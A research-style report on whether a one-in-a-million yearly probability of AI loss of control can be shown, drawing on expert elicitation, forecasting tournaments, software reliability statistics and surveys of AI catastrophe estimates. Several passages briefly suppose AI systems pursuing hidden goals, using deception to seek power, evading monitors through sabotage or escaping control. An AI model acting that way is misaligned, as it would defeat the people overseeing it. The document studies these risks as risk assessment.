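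The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When the researchers set weights using different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight got no weight with some groups and all of it with others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support performance weighting as a method but can't validate the particular weights in any one study.

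Another objection is that high scorers may have been lucky. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating artificial experts whose answers came from random colleagues. If experts didn't differ in skill, the original panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. By chance, two or three of the 49 panels would have had an average calibration score above those of 95% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. Some experts are better than their colleagues at this, although the researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of panels. The result shows that skill persists from one seed question to another in the same study, but not whether it extends to a different kind of question. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote the most favourable tests of it, so further tests by outsiders would be useful.

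Nuclear regulators have been cautious about weighting experts by performance. In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission ran eight joint expert panels on the consequences of reactor accidents. The panels answered 1,920 questions on topics such as how radioactive material spreads through the air. Goossens and Cooke report in *Expert judgement elicitation on probabilistic accident consequence codes* that the project collected the answers needed for performance weighting but gave every expert equal weight, mainly to keep different modelling approaches in the result. The NRC's 2024 guidance still listed advice on weighting experts' inputs as future work.

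### Forecasts of AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasts about AI itself. Its 169 participants were either subject specialists or superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records on short-term questions. They forecast events ranging from AI test scores in the next few years to human extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that were resolved first. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

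| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four failures involved rapid progress in language models, so they are not independent. A forecaster who missed that trend would have been wrong on every row. Estimates of small probabilities for AI outcomes can be wrong in the same way, because a single mistaken assumption may affect a whole set of them, as a wrong value for the viscosity of air affected Millikan's.

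The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the full set of questions. Forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the specialists' was 0.60 million. Typical participants in both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

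Such questions provide very little evidence about which small probability was right. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 1% gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who said one in a million gets a penalty of almost zero. If it does happen, their penalties are 0.98 and almost exactly 1. The scores are nearly the same either way, although one forecast was 10,000 times the other.

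The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This may be because 38 questions are too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones, or because skill at short-run forecasting has little to do with judging catastrophes decades away. In either case, a regulator with two conflicting estimates of AI risk could not use these results to decide which to believe.

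More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The outcome will help show which group better understood the pace of AI progress, but it will still test only probabilities thousands of times larger than one in a million.

### The format of the question

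The way a question asks for a very small probability can greatly change the answer. In survey experiments connected with the tournament, members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage typically said a few per cent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events and their odds, typically gave a figure far below one in a million.

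Changing the format alone therefore moved the typical answer from far above the one-in-a-million target to below it, though the tournament's question covered the rest of the century rather than a single year. We can't tell from the experiment which format is better. A percentage scale may push people towards whole numbers such as 1% or 5%, which would exaggerate tiny risks. A list of rare events may lead people to assume that the right answer is somewhere on it. Specialists who have thought about AI risk for years might be harder to sway than the public, but the engineers in the NRC's pilot projects also struggled with very small probabilities.

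An organiser could ask the same panel in both formats and publish both results. If the results differed by a factor of thousands, the experts would evidently have no settled belief about such small probabilities for the elicitation to record. In its review of the tournament, the institute listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

### From the 5% quantile to one in a million

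None of this research shows that an expert who is well calibrated at 5% and 95% will also be well calibrated at one in a million. The classical model was not designed to test this, and its calibration score counts how many true values fall beyond a quantile but ignores how far beyond they fall. In the worked example, the three true values above the expert's 95% quantile could have exceeded it by 1% or by a factor of a thousand, and her score would have been 0.002 either way.

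The classical model produces a complete probability curve for each expert, so an analyst could read a one-in-a-million value from it, but that value would come almost entirely from the analyst's assumptions rather than the expert's answers. The model spreads the top 5% of probability evenly between the expert's 95% quantile and the upper end of the span. For the expert who answered 40, 50 and 60 for a quantity between 0 and 100, the value with a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded is 99.999. If the quantity had no natural limit and the analyst ended the span at 200, the same three answers would give 199.997.

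A better curve might not solve the problem. In studies that had asked experts for 25% and 75% quantiles as well as the usual three, Rongen and colleagues removed those two and tried to recover them from the rest. Neither the usual curve nor a more flexible one predicted them well, even though the missing values lay between quantiles the experts had given. A one-in-a-million value lies far outside those quantiles.

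Estimating a quantity is also a different task from estimating the chance of an event. Cooke proposed a version of his model for event probabilities, but Hanea and Nane report that analysts have seldom used it and that it needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores. They see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task transfers to another. A couple of studies found that experts who were better at giving quantiles for separate quantities were worse at judging how those quantities depend on one another. This matters for AI safety because estimating the chance that several safeguards fail together requires that kind of judgement.

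Even a small technical correction could matter when probabilities are very low. Hanea and Nane note that experts who think a percentage is tiny sometimes give zero as their 5% quantile, which the model doesn't allow. Analysts usually fix this by adding a very small number, such as 10^-8. This is harmless for an estimate of the percentage of children who are unvaccinated. But if the quantity were a yearly probability of catastrophe, and the analyst worked on a logarithmic scale, choosing 10^-8 instead of 10^-5 would make that quantile a thousand times smaller.

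Suitable seed questions would also be hard to find for an AI panel. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same subject as the target whose answers will be known soon after the elicitation, and treat past results from a neighbouring subject as a last resort. Colson and Cooke report that scores on general-knowledge questions don't predict how experts perform in their own fields, so those questions are no substitute. For loss of control, the best candidates are probably unpublished safety results, such as how often a monitoring system misses a deliberate attempt at sabotage. But an expert could learn typical rates of such failures without knowing how often they would lead to a catastrophe.

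Colson and Cooke say expert judgement suits quantities that someone could measure in principle, such as the toxicity of a new chemical in humans, where tests on other animals offer a starting point. They consider it unsuitable for fields with no relevant science or related measurements, and give the behaviour of a god as an extreme example. Loss of control over AI falls somewhere between these two examples.

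Seed questions would still be useful on such a panel, because they could identify experts whose 90% ranges miss half the time. Passing would be much weaker evidence about an expert's accuracy at very small probabilities. Across ten seed questions, a calibrated expert should expect 0.00001 true values to fall beyond her one-in-a-million quantile. An expert whose extreme quantiles were wrong by a factor of a thousand should expect only 0.01, so both would almost certainly see none.

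## Statistical and logical limits on showing a one-in-a-million probability

Confirming a one-in-a-million probability would take far more trials or test questions than anyone is likely to have for AI loss of control.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set that chance to 5%:

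(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability p is the value at which that record would have had a 5% chance of happening, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a valve has opened correctly 300 times in a row, an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. An upper bound of one in a million per year requires about 3 million system-years without a failure, and a fleet of 400 reactors would need 7,500 years to accumulate them.

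Because the target for loss of control is worldwide, each year counts as only one trial. Ten years without a loss of control would put the upper bound on its probability at about 26% per year. Counting every copy of an AI system as a separate trial doesn't help, even if the copies were independent. If a million copies run at once, each must have a yearly probability below one in a trillion for the world to meet the target. Showing that would take 3 trillion copy-years, or 3 million years with a million copies running.

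### Catching an overconfident forecaster

The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster's record. Suppose she gives a probability of one in a million to each of many independent events whose true probability is 1 in 10,000. She would have to answer about 30,000 such questions before she could expect three of the events to happen, and even then there would be a 5% chance that none happened and her record looked perfect. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, so reaching 30,000 would take about 174 tournaments of that size, with every question about an event of this kind.

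The mistake barely changes the Brier score. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (p − q)² to the expected score. Here that is about one in 100 million per question, or 0.0003 summed over all 30,000 questions.

A logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence more heavily. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so each time an unexpected event occurs, a forecaster who said 1 in a million receives a penalty of 13.8 points, compared with 9.2 for a colleague who correctly said 1 in 10,000. But whenever the event doesn't occur, the overconfident forecaster scores slightly better under either rule. After 1,000 such questions, there is a 90% chance that none of the events has occurred and she is ahead.

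### Why testing can't establish very high software reliability

Software engineers ran into this limit decades ago, when aircraft makers began to rely on computers for functions that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is about one in a million per year of continuous operation. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and it would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

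Fixing faults as they appear doesn't sufficiently shorten the testing needed to show a very low failure probability. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, and the remaining ones show up more and more rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

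Another approach is redundancy. Three teams could write separate versions of a program, so that the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

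Testing can't rule out rarer joint failures either. Butler and Finelli imagine software versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of tests would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who therefore assumed that the versions fail independently would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. A developer who multiplies together the failure rates of several AI safeguards could make the same mistake.

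Littlewood and Strigini also considered what an observer with no prior opinion can infer from a good track record. If a system has run without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it runs without failure for a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%. The observer would need to see about a million years without failure before the chance of failure in the next year fell to one in a million.

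A development method's record is similarly weak evidence. After n successes in n projects, the same kind of observer should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. If a company had released 20 AI models without losing control of any, the observer would give the next one a 21/22 probability of success and a 4.5% chance of failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the problem and found that their basic message still held. They objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit, since what an assessor can show depends on the system and the evidence available. Faster computers had made much more simulated testing feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation and the checks on its results could be trusted. AI developers can also run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but the results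 would support a very low probability only if the tests resembled real use and the systems behaved the same way in both.

### Adding prior confidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, such as how carefully its makers checked the design. Bayesian methods combine that prior knowledge with the test record. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify such a detailed opinion. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that experts tend to judge probabilities well only where they make predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as bookmakers do.

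In one approach, the assessor gives just one number, the probability that the software has no dangerous faults. The calculation then assumes that faulty software would fail at whatever rate makes the prediction worst. If she is 90% sure that the software is fault-free, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail. A record of operation without failure raises her confidence that it will keep working for a limited period. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) shows that, with the same 90% starting point, a fleet of vehicles that has run without a mishap has about a 94% chance of completing five times as much operation again without one.

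Prior confidence in a system's safety can greatly reduce the testing needed to demonstrate it. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a fatality. Bishop and colleagues cite an analysis that reduces this to 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. The reduction comes entirely from this prior belief, so it is justified only to the extent that the belief is.

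Relying on a convenient prior can also make an assessor greatly underestimate how much testing she needs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) started with an assessor who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She needs 4,602 failure-free demands to be about 99% sure that the software will handle the next 46. When they kept only a few features of her beliefs and assumed the worst about the rest, she needed between about 39,000 and 47,000.

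These methods also depend on the quality of the record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines tests whose results may be linked. A long run of successes could mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests are so similar that each adds little evidence. A cautious assessor who allows for the second possibility may have to become less confident as successes accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that count a safety monitor's errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers. Assessors using such records could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to be cautious.

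Strigini and Povyakalo's formula gives the prior confidence needed to reach the one-in-a-million target. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that AI loss of control is impossible, and ten years then pass without one. In the worst case, the probability for the next year is still about 1 in 270. To get it down to one in a million, she would have had to start with less than about a 1 in 35,000 chance that loss of control was possible at all. Nearly all of that result comes from her initial opinion rather than from the ten quiet years. Bishop and colleagues don't expect substantial prior confidence in zero risk even for self-driving cars sold to the public, which do a much narrower job than general-purpose AI systems.

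### The chance that the argument is wrong

An expert who says one in a million usually has an argument for it, and the argument may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities. If X is the catastrophe, then

P(X) = P(X | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(X | argument flawed) × P(flawed).

A risk report supplies only P(X | argument sound). Suppose that figure is one in a million, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be 1% if it did. The total is

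0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. That is eleven times the reported figure, and about 90% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the argument until it yields one in a billion would still leave the total at about 1 in 100,000.

The table gives the total for other assumptions, keeping the reported figure at one in a million.

| Chance of a serious flaw | Total if the flawed-case risk is 10% | Total if it is 1% | Total if it is 0.1% |
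|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 910,000 |

Error rates in science and medicine make it hard to believe that only one in a million safety assessments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a study which found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher, although some retractions are for misconduct. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and one sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of its statistical results. None of these is a close match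 for a safety assessment, which may get much more checking than an ordinary paper.

A safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory is a closer match. Some physicists had worried that the collider might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. The analysis behind the report used about 30 steps to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chain would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

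The analysis was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed any other outcome. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their new limit was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that the danger is real, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed.

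The hardest part is estimating the risk of disaster if the argument that AI is safe turns out to be flawed. Someone who loses faith in that argument is left with the views of other informed people, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities of disaster they claim are very far from tiny. Suppose this person's fallback estimate is a 10% risk over the century, or roughly 1 in 1,000 per year. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed would then contribute a risk of about one in a million per year, which is the entire allowance.

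Extra uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower an estimate of one in a million, because almost any alternative is higher. With moderate estimates, it could just as easily do either. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their own argument could be wrong. In one of their examples, the argument raises a reported figure of one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance that they were mistaken should still raise the figure to about one in 10 million.

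### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic explosion could start a runaway fusion reaction in the air or the oceans. According to the novelist Pearl Buck's account of her interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, published in a magazine in 1959, the scientists would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Their calculations reportedly put it slightly lower.

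Hans Bethe, who worked on the original calculations, disputed this, saying that nobody had calculated a probability because the physics showed that ignition was impossible. A 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller fits Bethe's description better than Compton's. It compares the energy that fusion in hot air would release with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, and concludes that the losses would always be greater. It still recommends further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

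If Bethe was right, three in a million did not measure the risk. It may have been a limit Compton had in mind, or just a way of saying "negligible". The physicists' real uncertainty was about whether they had left something out of their model, and the energy comparison could not be used to check this. Los Alamos designers made such an omission in a different model in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing crew, one of whom died.

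In 2025 Tegmark and three students at MIT proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligent AI system. Tegmark reported an estimate of about 90%. A company that published such a figure would have to reveal its assumptions, which would be useful. But the bomb physicists could work from known laws and measured reaction rates, whereas an AI company would have to judge how a future system would behave and how well people could supervise it. The flawed-argument formula also applies to high estimates, and doubts about the model would lower a figure of 90%.

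### When tiny probabilities are justified

People rightly accept some very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that nobody could run a lottery without correctly predicting probabilities below one in a million. A player who picks six numbers from 49 has one chance in 13,983,816 of matching them all, because there are that many combinations and the machine is built to make them equally likely. Lotteries also sell enough tickets to check whether players win about as often as predicted. An estimate of the probability of loss of control can't be calculated by counting equally likely outcomes or checked against past results in this way.

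Physical evidence can justify a tiny probability even when the event has never happened. The Moon and stars have survived billions of years of cosmic rays, many with more energy than any human collider can produce. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider worried that it might create black holes, and the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave a three-part answer. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that the Earth would have captured harmlessly. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

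Each layer matters only if the previous one fails, so the combination is much stronger than any single layer. Giddings and Mangano's paper gives no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of a probability below 10^-40, and argues that so small a number isn't robust because the chance that the estimate is wrong is much greater. The astronomical evidence is good reason to think the collider is safe, but it can't justify a probability that low.

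AI loss of control has no equivalent of the cosmic rays, and no established theory limits what advanced AI systems will do. A physical limit may exist for a particular system, such as a small chess program on a computer with no network connection. But the one-in-a-million target covers every system in the world, including those that developers build during the year.

A sceptic can't dismiss loss of control as no more plausible than the idea that dropping a pencil might end the world. Ord and colleagues argue that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. For AI, researchers have proposed specific mechanisms, such as training that produces harmful goals which people fail to notice. A mechanism doesn't make the event probable, but it removes the symmetry that makes the pencil safe to ignore.

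Relying on several independent arguments could still lower the risk that all of them are flawed. If two arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were seriously flawed would be one in a million. A developer might argue that its AI systems lack the skills to escape control, that monitors would catch an attempt, and that staff could shut the systems down. But all three arguments depend on measurements of what the systems can do, so all three could fail if testers have underestimated the systems' abilities.

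## What surveys and forecasting panels on AI catastrophe have found

Most informed people think AI catastrophe is more likely than one in a million, so a developer can't cite their agreement to support that target, which nobody can confirm by waiting to see what happens. When researchers have asked for bottom-line estimates, the typical answers have usually been at least ten times the target, and often thousands of times. The main exception is a 2022 forecast in which superforecasters gave AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction by 2030.

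### The 2026 expert panel

The most recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Each month, 339 selected experts from industry, academia and policy make forecasts about AI (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the organisers said they would add questions about risk in later waves.

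The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth survey wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public. The central question was about a global catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity (more than 800 million people) within five years.

Experts answered questions about two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is just a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

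| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is true for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it doesn't show how widely their answers varied.

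An expert's overall estimate depends on how likely she thinks each scenario is. But if she gave the median answer in both, and no other scenario is safer than slow progress, her overall estimate for 2030 must be at least 0.08% to be consistent with those answers. Spread over the four and a half years that remained, that is about 1 in 5,600 per year, or 180 times the target.

These figures are not estimates of loss of control, which is a different event and could be more or less probable.

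The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts on this question. Their reputation for being less worried about AI comes from their answers about disasters that kill millions of times as many people.

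### The MIT Delphi study

Estimates from the MIT study of 272 experts are far higher, mainly because it counts many more events as catastrophes. Saeri, Graham and colleagues collected the answers in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published them in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They invited 826 people, found through their own database and colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The others came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, which may have attracted people who were more worried than average. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

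Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as usual, then assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if practices don't change. The risk closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which includes AI systems that use deception to seek power. It averaged about 17% with current practices and 9% with mitigations. A related category, AI with dangerous capabilities, averaged 21.5%, but it also covers people misusing those capabilities.

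An event could count as catastrophic on this scale if it caused $100 billion in losses, even if nobody died. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after experts in a pilot test pointed out that some risks already cause more damage than that. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the results as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". A reader of the article could easily miss that a purely financial disaster would also count.

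The 2026 panel's estimates show roughly how much the threshold matters. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of the smaller disaster, one that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion, by 2050 and, if it happened, a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, which is close to the MIT figure for misaligned AI. The panel's estimates for the death of 10% of humanity by 2030 were between 0.08% and 1%. The two studies used different experts and questions, but the comparison suggests that much of the MIT figure could reflect financial losses and other harms far short of mass death.

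The MIT figures are also means, and a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot. If nine out of ten experts put the chance of catastrophe at zero and the tenth put it at 90%, the mean would be 9% and the median zero. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, and they list misalignment among the risks with more disagreement. Some participants doubted that AI systems have goals. Another expected that by 2030 AI systems could do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on their own, enough to mount long cyberattacks on infrastructure.

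The answer format was poorly suited to small probabilities. An expert who works in whole percentage points can't give an answer between zero and 1%, and 1% over five years is about 2,000 times the yearly target. Even with mitigations, the average estimate was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, which one participant thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The figures are more useful for ranking the risks than for testing a claim of one in a million.

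### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the largest survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. To avoid hearing only from people with strong views, they offered payment and revealed little about the subject in advance. About 15% took part, giving 2,778 responses.

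The researchers randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question about extinction. In one version, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%. In another, they estimated the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The median of 661 answers was 10%. This second version is the closest any question in these studies came to covering loss of control, although it leaves out cases from which humanity eventually recovers.

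These medians are the wrong way round, because inability to control AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more probable than all the ways together. The two groups gave quite similar answers. Of those asked about control, 51% gave at least 10%, compared with 47% of those asked the general question, and that difference could be due to chance. But people tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can double the median.

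Neither version had a deadline, so converting the answers to yearly rates requires assuming a time period. Over 100 years, 5% is about 1 in 2,000 per year and 10% is about 1 in 950. A longer period would lower these rates, but it would have to be about 50,000 years for 5% to meet the target.

Some of the survey's other results make its exact figures hard to trust very far. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116, although the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

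Earlier surveys had similar results. In 2019, 524 AI researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines that outperform people at everything. The median for such an outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Even 2%, spread over a century, is about 200 times the target.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether specialists and superforecasters would come to agree about catastrophic risks, given time, arguments and incentives. According to a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants went through four stages, working in teams to refine their forecasts and write down their reasons. There were prizes for good explanations, which were meant to help others make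 better forecasts.

Rewarding accuracy was harder, because the outcomes of some forecasts will not be known until 2100. For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say and earned more if they were right. This gave participants a reason to study the arguments on both sides, but it also rewarded them for knowing other people's opinions, whether or not those opinions were correct.

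The tournament and the 2026 panel both defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament defined extinction caused by AI as AI reducing the human population to fewer than 5,000. The medians below come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI specialists.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
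| AI catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Months of debate did not produce agreement. When the tournament ended, the AI specialists' median probability of extinction caused by AI was eight times the superforecasters' median for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. Specialists and superforecasters also disagreed about the total risk from all causes. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist across all subjects gave human extinction a 6% chance by 2100, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster.

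Because the groups were small, Grace and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals for the median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The interval runs from 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters and from 0.49% to 10% for AI specialists. These intervals show how much the medians might change with a different sample of similar people, not how far individuals disagreed. Even the bottom of the superforecasters' interval is about 13 times the target. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought the two camps together again. The sceptics in that project put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, about 15 times the target.

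A few individuals have given much lower figures. Hadshar lists one estimate, by the writer Fodor, of 0.0005% by 2120, about a twentieth of the target. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the same date is 10%, but it covers extinction and any other event that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

### The estimates as yearly rates

The next table converts the main estimates to yearly probabilities in millionths, so the target is 1, with the original estimates in brackets. The conversions assume a constant yearly risk from the forecast to the end of the stated year.

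| Study and group | Event | To 2030 | To 2050 | To 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, experts, slow progress | Over 10% of people die | 180 (0.08%) | 410 (1%) | 270 (2%) |
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die | 2,200 (1%) | 2,100 (5%) | 1,400 (10%) |
| MIT study, current practices | Misaligned AI causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 37,000 (mean 17%) | not asked | not asked |
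| MIT study, with mitigations | Same | 19,000 (mean 9%) | not asked | not asked |
| 2023 survey, AI researchers | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | not asked | not asked | 510 (5%, assuming 100 years) |
| 2023 survey, AI researchers | Same, from inability to control AI | not asked | not asked | 1,100 (10%, assuming 100 years) |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | Over 10% of people die | 430 (0.35%) | 1,800 (5%) | 1,600 (12%) |
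| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Over 10% of people die | 12 (0.01%) | 260 (0.73%) | 280 (2.13%) |
| 2022 tournament, AI specialists | Extinction | 24 (0.02%) | 390 (1.1%) | 390 (3%) |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 0.12 (0.0001%) | 11 (0.03%) | 49 (0.38%) |

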